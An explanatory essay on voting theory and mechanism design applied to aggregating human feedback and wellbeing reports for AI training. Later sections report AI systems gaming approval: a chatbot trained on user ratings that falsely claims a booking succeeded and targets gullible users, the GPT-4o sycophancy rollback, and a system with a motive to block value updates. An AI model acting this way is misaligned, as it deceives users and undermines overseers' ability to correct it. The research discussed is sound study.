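A simple vote between the library and the pool gives people no reason to lie, but adding a third project can give them one. In the 1970s the philosopher Allan Gibbard and the economist Mark Satterthwaite independently proved that when at least three options can win and people may have any preferences, the only strategyproof rule that leaves nothing to chance is a dictatorship, where the same person always decides.

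Conitzer and Sandholm's *Complexity of Mechanism Design* describes a layer of software that exaggerates on people's behalf. It takes each person's honest answer and passes on whichever answer serves that person best. Nobody has a reason to lie to the software, and the town makes the same decisions as it did when people exaggerated for themselves. Economists call this the revelation principle. It means that an honest rule can achieve anything a manipulable one can, provided the software knows as much about the other residents as each person does.

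### What Gibbard and Hylland proved

Adding chance helps less than we might hope. In *Straightforwardness of Game Forms with Lotteries as Outcomes*, Gibbard (1978) proved that if a rule gives everyone a best answer, whatever they want and whatever the others do, it amounts to a lottery over simpler rules. Under each of these, either only one person can influence the result or only two fixed options can win. For example, the town could draw a resident's name from a hat and build that person's favourite project, or draw two projects and hold a vote between them. The theorem covers answers of any form, including numbers from 0 to 10, as long as there are finitely many possible answers. Gibbard had already proved the same for rankings in *Manipulation of Schemes that Mix Voting with Chance* (1977).

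The town can still learn something about strength of feeling from these rules. Eva values projects A, B and C at 1, 0.6 and 0. Suppose the town draws her name and offers her either B for certain or a coin toss between A and C. The coin toss is worth 0.5 to her on average, so she takes B. If B were worth less than 0.5 to her, she would take the coin toss. Her choice shows how she values B relative to A and C, but not how her feelings compare with Finn's. No rule that Gibbard's theorem allows can use the comparison with Finn.

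Another flaw in offering Eva this choice is that the town might not build A even if everyone liked it best. The economist Aanund Hylland proved that if a rule must choose an option whenever it is everyone's favourite, the only rule that keeps honesty the best choice is random dictatorship, in which each person has a fixed chance of being the one who decides. *Strategy-proof Cardinal Decision Schemes* (Dutta, Peters and Sen, 2005) gives a simpler proof of his unpublished result. This proof assumes that everyone's numbers already run from 0 for their worst option to 1 for their best, so scaling people's answers this way doesn't avoid the result.

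Random dictatorship would do fairly well for Eva, Finn and Gus. Each project would have a one in three chance, and the average total would be 1.43, compared with 1.6 for B. But it can do far worse in other cases. Dutta and his co-authors imagine 1,000 people choosing among 1,001 options. Each person has a different favourite, but they all have the same second choice, which a random dictator would never pick. If people value their favourite at 1, their second choice at 0.9 and everything else at 0, the shared second choice would produce a total of 900, while random dictatorship would always produce a total of 1.

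### Settling for a weaker guarantee

The town could instead guarantee honesty only for people with certain preferences. In *Strategyproof Randomized Social Choice for Restricted Sets of Utility Functions*, Lederer (2025) studies a rule that picks a project if more than half of the voters name it as their favourite, and otherwise picks at random from all the projects that somebody named. With three projects, you have no reason to lie if you prefer your first choice to your second by at least as much as you prefer your second to your third.

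Finn and Gus meet this condition, but Eva doesn't, because her gaps are 0.4 and 0.6. If all three are honest, each project has an equal chance of winning, which gives her an expected value of 0.53. If she names B as her favourite instead, B wins with two of the three votes and she gets 0.6 for certain. In this case her lie also benefits the town, because B has the highest total.

Lederer proves that the town can't do much better for people like Eva. Suppose voters may be almost indifferent between their top two options, and the rule never picks an option when there is another that everyone prefers. Then a strategyproof rule can't guarantee an option a chance of winning much higher than its share of first-choice votes, which is the chance random dictatorship already gives it.

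Börgers and Smith (2014), in *Robust mechanism design and dominant strategy voting rules*, keep random dictatorship as a fallback but let people replace it with a compromise if everybody agrees. The 1,000 people above could then get their shared second choice, though any one of them could block it. Each person's best answer now depends on what they expect the others to do, so the rule no longer guarantees honesty. But everyone can expect to do at least as well as under random dictatorship, although some may regret the compromise once they learn what the others wanted.

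### The median

The impossibility theorems assume that people may have any preferences. This is often too pessimistic when the town is deciding how much of something to provide. Suppose Ana wants 0.3 of the pool's opening hours to go to swimming lengths, Dan wants 0.4 and Ben wants 0.7. If the town uses the median, the share is 0.4. Ana would like a lower share, but reporting 0 or minus a million changes nothing, because hers is already the lowest report. She can move the median only by reporting more than 0.4, which raises it. Ben would like a higher share, but he can move the median only by reporting less than 0.4, which lowers it. Dan already has what he wants. Nobody gains by exaggerating, even on an unbounded scale.

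This requires everyone to have one favourite share and to like other shares less the further they are from it, which economists call single-peaked preferences. Suppose a swimming coach wants all the hours but would rather have none than half, because with none her club would get a grant to train elsewhere. If the other two people report 0 and 0.5, her honest answer of 1 makes the median 0.5, so she does better by reporting 0. Many choices also have no natural order that everyone would agree on, such as the choice between a library, a pool and a hospital.

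The median also doesn't depend on how much people care. If 51 people want none of the hours to go to lengths and 49 want all of them, the median is 0. If everyone loses welfare in proportion to the square of the distance, as before, the total loss is 49 at the median and about 25 at the mean, which is the minimum. When everyone cares equally, the loss at the median is never more than twice the minimum, because the median is always within one standard deviation of the mean. There is no such limit if some people care more than others. The median would still be 0 even if lengths were the only exercise that the 49 could do without pain.

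### Paying for the harm to others

The economists William Vickrey, Edward Clarke and Theodore Groves developed a way to make people honest about how much they care, by charging them for the harm their reports do to everyone else. Suppose a town can build either a library, which is worth $100 to Ana, or a pool, which is worth $300 to Ben. It builds whichever project has the higher total reported value. If Ben weren't there, Ana would get her library, so his report costs her $100 and he pays $100. Ana pays nothing, because the town would build the pool with or without her.

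In each row of this table, the other person is honest:

| Claim | Town builds | Payment | Gain after paying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana claims $100 (honest) | Pool | $0 | $0 |
| Ana claims $400 | Library | $300 | −$200 |
| Ben claims $300 (honest) | Pool | $100 | $200 |
| Ben claims $1 million | Pool | $100 | $200 |
| Ben claims $50 | Library | $0 | $0 |

Ana can still win by exaggerating, but she would pay $300 for something worth $100 to her. Ben gains nothing by claiming a million, because his claim affects whether he wins but not how much he pays.

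The rule works for any number of people and projects. If r(x) stands for a person's reported value for project x, and the town builds x*, person i pays

$$t_i = \max_x \sum_{j \neq i} r_j(x) - \sum_{j \neq i} r_j(x^*)$$

The first term is the most that the others could have had without person i, and person i's report can't change it. So person i wants the town to choose the project with the highest sum of person i's true value and everyone else's reports. The town does this if person i reports honestly.

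The rule escapes the impossibility theorems by assuming that all people are neutral about risk, don't care what happens to their friends or enemies, and value money independently of everything else about the outcome. Conitzer and Sandholm call this assumption "quite unrealistic" and add that charging people this way would often be politically impossible.

The most serious objection is that it favours the rich. In the earlier example where Ana is rich and Ben is poor, their honest claims would be $1,000 for the library and $300 for the pool, although Ben has more welfare to gain. The town would build the library and charge Ana $300. Giving Ben the $300 as compensation would ruin the incentives, because he could claim $999, still lose, and receive $999. So the money has to go to somebody whose claims don't affect the amount.

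The payments also deter only people who lie alone. Suppose Ana has a friend who values the library at $100, and they both claim $1 million. Either claim is enough for the library to win without the other, so neither of them has to pay anything. One person with two accounts could do the same.

Researchers have proposed similar payments for AI training. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes versions for combining several people's preferences into one model, along with older methods that use payments to get honest answers to subjective questions when nobody can check the answers. Kleine Buening and colleagues avoid payments in their work on human feedback because such payments are often impractical.

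### Votes at a rising price

Under quadratic voting, one vote costs $1, two cost $4 and three cost $9. Suppose each extra vote has a chance p of changing the result, and getting your way is worth u dollars to you. Buying v votes then gives you an expected net benefit of

$$puv - v^2$$

This is highest when v = pu/2, so someone who cares three times as much buys three times as many votes. If every vote cost the same, people would buy either none or as many as they could afford.

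Quadratic voting can fix the majority vote from earlier, where 60 people prefer the library by 1 unit and 40 prefer the pool by 3. Suppose a unit is worth $100 to each of them and everyone thinks each vote has a 2% chance of deciding the result. The library's supporters buy one vote each and the pool's supporters buy three, so the pool wins by 120 to 60. But if the pool's supporters read a poll, think they have probably lost, and put the chance at 0.5%, they buy only 0.75 votes each, and the library wins by 60 to 30. Quadratic voting is therefore not strategyproof, because the best number of votes to buy depends on what you think other people will do.

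It also has the same problem with wealth. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Critch and colleagues, 2020) points out that how much people care is hard to infer from what they will pay, especially when some are richer than others. The town could give everyone 100 credits to use instead of money, but credits are worthless outside the vote, so someone who hardly cares about any of the decisions will still spend all 100.

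### A limited number of strong claims

People have less reason to call everything important if they can only do so a few times. Casella and Gelman (2008), in *A simple scheme to improve the efficiency of referenda*, suggest that when a ballot has several proposals, each voter should get one vote on each proposal plus a bonus vote to add to any one of them.

Suppose the town votes on bus routes on the same day as it chooses between the library and the pool. The 40 people who want the pool use their bonus votes on it, while the 60 who mildly prefer the library use theirs on the buses. If a bonus vote counts the same as an ordinary one, the pool wins 80 to 60.

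Casella and Gelman prove that if people's strength of feeling about each proposal follows the same statistical pattern, everyone should vote for what they want and put their bonus vote on the issue they care about most. The bonus vote shouldn't count for too much, because that would make every other decision more of a gamble. In a model where both sides feel equally strongly on average, the benefit per person fades as the electorate grows. It lasts if voters are evenly divided and one side tends to feel more strongly. They base the assumption of even division on a study of more than 800 California ballot propositions, where it was typical.

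If the patterns differ between proposals, where people use their bonus vote is a less reliable guide to what they care about. For example, if 60% of voters will use theirs on the library and only 10% on the buses, then by Casella and Gelman's formula, your bonus vote is better used on the library only if you care about it at least 1.47 times as much as the buses. This is because a bonus vote is less likely to change the result when many other people are using theirs on the same proposal.

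The economists Matthew Jackson and Hugo Sonnenschein extended the idea in 2007. Suppose the town has 100 decisions to make and knows that people typically have a lot at stake in 10 of them. It could let everyone mark exactly 10 decisions as important. Ana can still lie about the library, but only by giving up a claim on something that matters more to her. Jackson and Sonnenschein proved that such a rule gets as close as you like to the best result as the number of decisions grows. According to Casella and Gelman, however, the rule is complicated to design, and the planner has to know a great deal about people's preferences in advance.

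These methods assume that people's needs are roughly similar. Dan is in constant pain and may have a lot at stake in 40 of the 100 decisions, while a healthy neighbour may have a lot at stake in two. Both get 10 marks, so Dan has to leave out 30 things that matter to him, while his neighbour uses eight marks on things that hardly matter to him. Casella and Gelman defend the assumption by imagining that people choose the voting rule before they know what they will care about. Everybody is alike at that point, and a bonus vote can make sense for all of them. This seems a good argument for using a bonus vote in an ordinary referendum, but it doesn't help the town find out that Dan needs more than his neighbour.

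### Honest feedback for language models

*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) treats the people who rate an AI's outputs as strategic once they understand how a developer combines their ratings. In an example from Kleine Buening and colleagues, Ana cares only about how brief a chatbot is, and Ben cares only about how friendly it is. One style of reply scores 0.5 on both, while another scores 0.75 for brevity and 0 for friendliness. If Ana and Ben are both honest, the developer chooses the first style because its total is 1, against 0.75 for the second. But if Ana claims to dislike friendliness as much as she likes brevity, her reported score for the first style falls to 0. The totals become 0.5 and 0.75, so the developer chooses the second style. This raises Ana's actual score from 0.5 to 0.75 and lowers Ben's from 0.5 to 0.

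As described earlier, one strategic person can do almost unlimited damage to an existing training method. But Kleine Buening and colleagues also prove that, with k people giving feedback, any strategyproof method can do k times worse than the best policy, meaning the best way for the AI to behave. The proof turns training into an election and applies Gibbard's theorem. The worst case is much like the earlier example of 1,000 people, where everyone has a different favourite and likes the same second choice almost as much. Collecting more data doesn't help, because the result holds even if the developer knows exactly what everyone has reported.

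The method gets around this by adding conditions under which a median works. It estimates how much each person values each feature of the AI's behaviour, such as brevity, along with a margin of error, then takes the median for each feature separately. Because the estimates are uncertain, it chooses the policy that does best under the least favourable medians that the margins allow, which is why it is called pessimistic. If Ana likes brevity, she can't change the median's sign by claiming to love it when the median person dislikes it, and she has nothing to gain from exaggerating when the median person already likes it.

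The method needs three conditions. People's values have to be a weighted sum of features that the developer already knows. The AI has to be able to produce any combination of those features within fixed limits, so that the developer can settle each one separately. And each person has to compare a wide enough range of outputs to show what they would think of any policy, not just the best one. The most anyone can then gain by lying is roughly proportional to

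$$\sqrt{d/n}$$

where d is the number of features and n is the number of comparisons each person makes. Four times as many comparisons would halve the incentive to lie. It doesn't disappear completely, because an estimate can be wrong about whether somebody likes a feature at all.

The second condition is the hardest to meet. It fails whenever more of one thing means less of another, as when a reply can't be both brief and complete, or a town can't afford both a library and a pool.

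Kleine Buening and colleagues also conclude that the method approaches the best policy as the numbers of people and comparisons grow. This seems to require that the median opinion also be close to the average one. If 60 people prefer the library by 1 point and 40 prefer the pool by 3 points, the median person prefers the library while the average favours the pool. Adding more people in the same proportions would not change this.

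More recently, *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* examined another way to restrict preferences. It treats each request to an AI as a separate choice between two responses and settles each one by a vote. This is strategyproof if what people want in one case doesn't depend on what happens in the others. One version follows the preference of a randomly chosen person on each request. A developer can get the same results on average by training a single model to choose each response about as often as people would.

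The loss from this random choice can be arbitrarily large, because a small group may care enormously about something that most people mildly oppose. But the loss was modest in real data on kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and chatbot replies. This is encouraging, but the study inferred the strength of people's preferences from their choices between pairs, and someone who always picks the pool looks much the same whether it is worth 4 units to them or 40.

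### Learning from what people do

People can lie on a survey without giving anything up, but misleading someone through their actions can mean spending the day on something they don't enjoy. Fickinger and colleagues study an AI that watches several people act and then acts on behalf of all of them. Each person cares about the direct result of their own action and about how it influences the AI. If the direct result matters enough to them, everyone acts honestly, whatever rule the AI uses to combine what it sees.

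In the clearest example, three voters choose among three options by plurality vote, where the option with the most votes wins and ties are broken at random. Each voter's values for the three options add up to 1. When votes have no direct effect on the people who cast them, one third of all possible preferences give a voter a reason to vote strategically. When voters care as much about the direct result of their own choice as about the group's decision, the share falls to one ninth.

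Suppose the town sets up temporary versions of A, B and C for a day and builds whichever gets the most visitors. Rescaled to add up to 1, Eva's values are 0.625, 0.375 and 0. Finn visits B and Gus visits C. If Eva visits A, there is a three-way tie, which is worth 0.333 to her on average. If she visits B instead, it wins and she gets 0.375. The lie gains her 0.042 from the town's decision but makes her day worse by 0.25. She will therefore be honest unless she cares more than six times as much about the town's decision as about her day out.

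Unfortunately, she probably does, because the day out lasts a few hours and the building may last for decades. Fickinger and colleagues' general guarantee also has a strict condition. If people value each outcome with a whole number from 0 to M, their own action has to matter more than M times as much to them as the AI's. In a simulation where two people steered an AI around a grid, the strategic person had a reason to be honest only when her own path mattered more than 100 times as much to her as the AI's.

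The idea is more convincing when people already behave honestly in their everyday lives. Microsoft released the chatbot Tay on Twitter in 2016, and in less than a day pranksters had taught it to make racist comments. Fickinger and colleagues argue that this wouldn't have happened if Tay had learned from people's work accounts, because people would have faced consequences for posting such things there.

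The AI also learns little about compromises from people's actions. Suppose one person values three options at 0.6, 0.4 and 0, and another values them at 0, 0.4 and 0.6. The middle option has the highest total, but neither person would choose it when acting alone. To find it, the AI would have to see what they do when their favourites aren't available. And if the AI has already changed what people enjoy, their actions will reflect the change just as their honest answers would. None of the rules in this section prevents that problem.

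## When the AI changes the people who report

Suppose Ana rates her life at 3 out of 10 and the optimiser's goal is to raise that rating to 10. It could find her a better job and a doctor who can fix her back. It could flatter her just before the survey, or make her afraid to complain. It could lower her expectations until her current life seems good. Or it could alter her more directly, with a drug or years of persuasion, so that she would be content with anything. Each of these could add 7 points to the total.

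A bounded scale limits what the optimiser can gain from any one person. If there were no maximum, it could ignore everybody else and get Ana to report a billion. On a scale that stops at 10, it can get only 7 more points from her before it has to move on to Ben. But in a town of 10,000 people who answer 6 on average, it could still gain 40,000 points through manipulation, and it would gain the most from the people with the lowest scores.

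Lowered expectations are hard to detect because the answers can be honest. The granddaughter in the Cantril ladder example answered 7 because she had 98 units of welfare out of a possible 140. If the optimiser persuades her that she could never have had more than 100, her honest answer becomes 9.8. Software companies can raise satisfaction even more easily. *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (Stray, Halevy and colleagues, 2022) mentions placebo controls, which may make users more satisfied without improving anything.

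### From smiles to simulated people

Bill Hibbard proposed in 2001 that an AI should learn to recognise happiness in people's faces, voices and body language, and treat it as a reward for its own behaviour. In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2015), he accepts that such an AI might alter people to make them express more happiness. One of his drawings shows an AI that earns its reward by helping someone, then operates on the person's brain so that it gets the reward whether it helps or not.

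His later design has two stages. The first system only observes and builds a statistical model of the world and the people in it. Separate assistants each talk to one person, so none of them learns enough about society to manipulate it. The second system uses the model to choose actions. For each possible future, it asks a simulation of each person to rate their recent experience from 0 to 1. Simulated parents or guardians answer for young children.

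Simulated Ana may answer differently on different runs, so the system takes an average. If w(z) is her answer in run z and P(z) is the probability of that run, her value for a future y is

$$u(y) = \frac{\sum_z P(z)\,w(z)}{\sum_z P(z)}$$

The sums cover only the runs in which she answers in time. The system then averages these values over everyone and looks for the actions that lead to the highest average.

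The flaw is that the Ana who answers lives in the future she is rating, and the system chooses that future. If it alters her, the altered Ana does the rating. Hibbard removes this reward by having people as they are now judge the future. Write u<sub>i</sub>(now, y) for the value that person i's present self gives to future y. With n people, the system maximises

$$U(y) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i u_i(\text{now}, y)$$

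To get these values, the system shows a simulation of present-day Ana an interactive simulation of the future, which she explores before giving a number. Her current state and the future are both uncertain, so the system weights the possibilities by their probabilities.

Suppose the town is considering three plans, and Ana and Ben would rate them like this:

| Plan | Rated by Ana and Ben afterwards | Rated by Ana and Ben now |
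|---|---|---|
| Build the pool | 0.4 and 0.9 (average 0.65) | 0.4 and 0.9 (average 0.65) |
| Build the pool and teach Ana to swim | 0.8 and 0.9 (average 0.85) | 0.7 and 0.9 (average 0.8) |
| Build nothing and drug them both | 1 and 1 (average 1) | 0.1 and 0.1 (average 0.1) |

The system would choose the drug if it asked people's future selves, but the swimming lessons if it asked their present selves. The lessons change Ana too, but she likes the idea of becoming someone who can swim. Asking people's present selves seems a reasonable way to tell teaching from manipulation, at least when they understand what the change would involve.

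### One person, one vote

Hibbard admits there is no rigorous basis for adding different people's values. But a system that couldn't combine them would have to follow one person, who would become a dictator. He compares the limits of 0 and 1 to the principle of "one person, one vote", because nobody can add more than 1 or less than 0 to the sum. He also expects averaging over many people to smooth out inconsistencies in individual answers.

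The comparison with voting has the same weakness as before, since Dan can't report that he has far more at stake than his neighbours. Simulating people doesn't prevent exaggeration either. If Ana would exaggerate because she knows how the system uses her answers, an accurate simulation of her would too.

An average also allows the system to neglect a few miserable people if enough others are doing well. Hibbard considers maximising the lowest value instead, in the spirit of Rawls, but thinks it politically unrealistic to help only the least contented. Someone whom nothing could console would also be a problem. His compromise is

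$$U(y) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i f\big(u_i(\text{now}, y)\big)$$

where f rises more and more slowly, like the square roots in the earlier example. Hibbard likens this to progressive taxation. It would be dangerous in the version that asks people's future selves, because it would make the most miserable people the most rewarding to alter.

The system also needs a rule for people who die. Suppose three people's values are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1, for an average of 0.6. If the system dropped the dead from its list, it could raise the average to 0.85 by letting the third person die. Hibbard instead gives a dead person a value of 0, so the death would lower the average to about 0.57. This rule wouldn't work if the system maximised the lowest value, because after one death the lowest value would be 0 whatever the system did. He also has the system count only people who exist when it makes a decision, so that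 it has no reason to create new people who are easy to please.

### Why present values aren't enough

Ana's present self may be wrong. If she has been afraid of water since childhood, she might give the swimming lessons 0.2 now and be grateful for them later. People can also be unsure of what they value. Hibbard describes experiments in which men chose between photographs of two women's faces, and the researchers sometimes secretly handed them the photograph they had rejected. Many then explained why they had preferred it. He takes this as a reason to ask simulated people to rate many specific futures instead of asking real people to write down their values. That may help, but simulations of those men would presumably be as easy to fool.

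The way the system presents a future could also mislead people. Simulated Ana explores only a short stretch of each future, so she might miss a disease that takes twenty years to develop. Hibbard accepts that people judge a future less accurately by looking at it than by living in it, but expects them on the whole to rate catastrophes low. That seems right for obvious catastrophes. But the system picks the highest-rated of an enormous number of futures, and a future can get a high rating because people don't see its faults.

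Values also go out of date. Hibbard thinks it would be a catastrophe for AI to run the world according to values that people had outgrown, so he wants the system to relearn them periodically. Suppose it does this every January. In December it judges outcomes by the values it learned the previous January, and it can predict that new values will lead it to act differently next month. It therefore has a reason to block the update or to stop people from changing their minds. Armstrong calls this problem motivated value selection.

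Hibbard responds by making the updates part of the system's definition, so that the system doesn't decide whether to carry them out. He later proposes a system that models itself to keep its design intention stable. But a system that can't refuse an update may still be able to influence what people want before the update happens. If its designers reward it for high scores afterward, it again gains by making people easy to please. Even without that motive, any change it causes in people will affect the values it learns next.

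### Training a chatbot on approval

Hibbard acknowledges that nobody could compute his equations exactly with the resources of this universe. Chatbot developers can collect a much simpler signal, the thumbs-up or thumbs-down that users give a conversation. This scale is about as bounded as a scale can be, because it has only two answers.

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) studied what happens when training rewards a model for getting more approval. The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model with safety training, and used other language models to play the users. In each round, the chatbot talked with the simulated users, they rated the conversations, and the researchers trained the chatbot towards the replies that were rated well. The study covered four kinds of use, with 28 variations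 and 128,000 starting points.

In one scenario, the chatbot tried to book a ticket for the user, but the booking tool failed. The user couldn't see this and tended to give a bad rating if the chatbot mentioned it. The chatbot learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, or to talk the user out of the trip. In therapy-like conversations, it learned to encourage people who already wanted to take drugs or steal. With people who were unsure whether to try something harmful, it learned to leave out the risks. It also learned to agree strongly with users' political opinions, however extreme. The chatbot developed these habits within a few rounds of training.

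At first, all the simulated users rewarded bad behaviour. This is unrealistic for therapy, so the researchers also tried a mixture in which only some users did, and gave those users backgrounds that hinted they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. Even when these users made up only 2% of the total, the chatbot learned to recognise and encourage them while treating the rest properly. A developer who read 100 random conversations would find about two bad ones. The trained models often scored no worse than before on standard tests for flattery and toxicity, and sometimes scored better.

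Williams and colleagues then tried to fix the problem by mixing safety examples into the training. This hardly reduced the harmful behaviour but improved the models' scores on safety tests. Using another model to filter out problematic conversations worked somewhat better, though it sometimes led the chatbot to learn subtler manipulation.

This was an early result with a small model, and the researchers chose situations where they expected trouble. It shows that training on approval can produce targeted manipulation, but not how often this happens in real products. It also shows a limit to Hibbard's solution. The present selves he would consult might have caught the false booking if they had seen that there was no ticket. But someone who craves a drug may want encouragement now, so asking their present self could lead to the same bad answer as the thumbs-up.

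### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to the company's first statement on the problem, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. A few days later, OpenAI explained more fully in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

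Among other changes, OpenAI had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, the tendency to flatter people or agree with them when the facts don't justify it.

Some of OpenAI's expert testers had said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. But the automated evaluations generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. None of the pre-release evaluations specifically tracked sycophancy. OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April, changed the model's instructions late on Sunday to reduce the harm, and began restoring the older version on Monday. The rollback took about 24 hours.

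The incident doesn't prove that the thumbs ratings were to blame, because OpenAI changed several things at once, including how the model used memory and recent data, and says only that each may have played a part. But *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), a post on its community forum, quotes the company's admission that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". The problem with the trial is clearer. It also relied on thumbs ratings, along with users' preferences and how much they used the model, and a model that had become better at winning approval would tend to do well on these measures whether or not it helped people. OpenAI has since committed to blocking releases over problems with a model's behaviour even when such trials look good.

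### Satisfied now, better off later

More recent research supports the worry that people rate AI highly when it isn't doing them good. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) looked for conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude that could distort people's beliefs, make moral judgments for them or take over their personal decisions. The most common severe risk, distorted beliefs, appeared in fewer than one in 1,000 of the 1.5 million conversations studied. But in a separate sample of over 500,000 conversations that users rated, those with a moderate or severe risk of these harms got a larger share of thumbs-up ratings than average.

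Ratings were lower when people seemed to recognise that the AI had harmed them. Conversations in which users sent a message the AI had written and immediately regretted it were rated much lower than average. But conversations in which users had apparently adopted false beliefs were rated above average. It makes sense that people don't give an AI a low rating for misleading them if they still believe what it said. But the sample includes only people who chose to give a rating, and we can't tell how they would have rated a better conversation.

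Sharma and colleagues also tested the kind of model developers use to predict which replies people will prefer. When they selected the replies it scored highest, the frequency of disempowering replies didn't change much. So training on predicted preferences needn't make this problem worse, but it may not fix it either.

*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that gives better evidence about cause and effect. The researchers randomly assigned people to discuss personal topics for three weeks with an AI that agreed with them, a neutral one or one that challenged them. A fourth group used no AI. The whole study had 1,364 participants. Those with the agreeable AI felt better after their conversations and found them more helpful. But they rated their satisfaction with their real-world social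 interactions at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 for those with the neutral AI.

The difference is small, and the researchers classed this measure as exploratory. They found no significant difference in how much time people spent with others. They suggest that an AI that effortlessly understands people raises the standard by which they judge their friends. If so, the AI changed how people judged their friendships rather than the friendships themselves. If an optimiser measured only satisfaction with the AI, its score would rise despite the loss. Users might not object. When 500 people in another of the experiments tried all three styles, 54.6% most wanted to continue with the agreeable one.

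*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) found a similar pattern in conversations about personal conflicts. People rated the sycophantic AI's replies as better, trusted it more and were more likely to say they would use it again, but they became less willing to repair the conflict. Some of the harm may fall on the other person in the conflict, who did not rate the conversation.

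Even ordinary advice may not do much for people's wellbeing. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025), an experiment, 2,302 people in the UK talked to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. About 75% of those who discussed their health, career or relationships said later that they had followed its advice. After two to three weeks, their wellbeing was no better than that of people who had discussed their hobbies. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) links sustained use of companion chatbots to lower wellbeing later, but the associations are very small and may have other causes.

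Satisfaction and benefit can also go together. *Can AI Help You Get Over Your Breakup?* (2026) compared a chatbot that helps people rethink their beliefs about a breakup with a survey-only session. When asked whether they would recommend it, people gave the chatbot 7.92 out of 10, against 5.80 for the survey. The chatbot also reduced their distress, and the benefit lasted at least a week. A high rating is therefore not a sign of manipulation, but we can't use it to determine whether somebody has got over a breakup or merely enjoyed talking about it.

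Ratings can also change while the AI stays the same. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) had 992 people ask an AI for relationship advice on five consecutive days. Some used a model that had information about them or remembered earlier conversations, while others used one that started afresh each day. Repeated use had a larger effect than personalisation on how useful people found the AI and how close they felt to it. A developer who introduced personalisation and then compared ratings from the first and fifth days could easily overestimate its effect.

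### A mode for long-term wellbeing

Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, propose that AI companies offer at least one opt-in mode that optimises for long-term wellbeing. They don't object to optimising for immediate approval when somebody wants working code, but they are concerned about personal advice, where a pleasant answer can do harm when it is repeated. In their example, a user keeps asking about somebody's mixed romantic signals. "They're probably just busy" may be a reasonable reply once, but after several weeks of it the user may still be avoiding an honest look at the relationship.

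The proposal sets out three tensions in its own approach. Something that feels good now may not help later. Satisfying one user may harm other people or weaken the beliefs that a society shares. And an AI that respects people's choices may fail to guide them, while one that guides them too firmly may provoke resistance. Under the proposal, users would choose among a concierge that does what they ask, a collaborator that thinks with them and a coach that challenges them. When the AI disagreed with a user, it would briefly explain why, and the user could overrule it.

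To train such a mode, developers would need to know what happened after the conversation. In 2022, Stray and colleagues listed optimising for long-term outcomes as an open problem for recommender systems. Anderson and colleagues suggest asking volunteers about their regrets, progress towards their goals and satisfaction with life days or weeks after a conversation, which would be the most expensive method. A cheaper one is to train a model to predict the eventual outcome from part of a conversation. The cheapest is to score each reply for features that psychologists associate with wellbeing, such as encouraging someone to see another person's point of view, though researchers would first have to check that these features lead to better outcomes.

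They want follow-up surveys to be voluntary and to collect as little as possible, since the surveys could be noisy and intrusive. They recognize that critics may call the mode paternalistic, and reply that people can leave it or overrule it, but admit that labels and default settings can still steer people. They also argue against changing only the product around the model and leaving its training alone, because the training would keep working against the changes.

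Waiting a few weeks before asking people should filter out the short-lived effects of flattery and give them time to notice a mistake. But it also brings back the problem Hibbard tried to remove, because the AI has already influenced the person who answers. Someone the AI has convinced of a conspiracy theory may report no regret. Sharma and colleagues found that most users who had acted on beliefs like this still held them.

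Hibbard relies on people's judgment before the AI affects them, while Anderson and colleagues rely on their judgment afterwards. A developer could require people's approval at both points. Ana would reject the drug beforehand, and she might reject the flattery afterwards. But this requirement would also rule out some good changes that she doesn't want yet, and it would miss cases where she starts out mistaken and the AI keeps her that way.

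### When the reporter is an AI

Developers have begun asking AI models about their welfare, although nobody knows whether they have any. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview includes a welfare assessment based on the model's self-reports and behaviour, automated interviews, and probes for emotion. According to *An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card*, the model said in 83% of the interviews that its self-reports might be unreliable because training had shaped them.

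Later models have also doubted their own answers. In *Claude Opus 5*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz summarises Anthropic's findings about a model from July 2026. Its mood was typically close to neutral, and it viewed its circumstances mildly positively. But 97% of the time it said its own reports were unreliable because it couldn't introspect. This is hard to interpret, since training may have produced the warning as well as the reports.

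Training can change what models say about themselves. *Functional Welfare for AI Safety* (2026) describes experiments that trained some models to report positive welfare and others, for comparison, to report distress. Companies may cause similar changes unintentionally. *The Two-Process Theory of Machine Self-Report* (2026) compares models before and after post-training, the stage in which developers turn a system that predicts text into an assistant. In 62 of 67 pairs, post-training increased the model's tendency to describe itself as having an inner life of warmth, absorption and meaning.

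Post-training also appears to make models less likely to claim experiences that developers might consider unsafe, though they can still readily attribute such experiences to others. Before post-training, a model's size was unrelated to how much it claimed these experiences (a correlation of 0.11). Afterwards, larger models claimed them less (−0.42). A model's cheerful reports may therefore reflect a personality that its developer trained into it, and its lack of complaints may only be a result of training too.

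Models' reports can also depend on how researchers describe a situation. *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance* (2026) found that changing the wording alone lowered Claude Opus 4.5's ratings by 1.48 on average, while a control condition produced no change. The effect was much smaller for GPT-5.1, at 0.38. The paper concludes that claims such as "our AI reports being content" deserve scepticism. *Don't Ask* (2026) asks models how happy they are and how happy "the assistant" seems in the conversation. If the answers were always the same, the model might only be describing the tone of the text.

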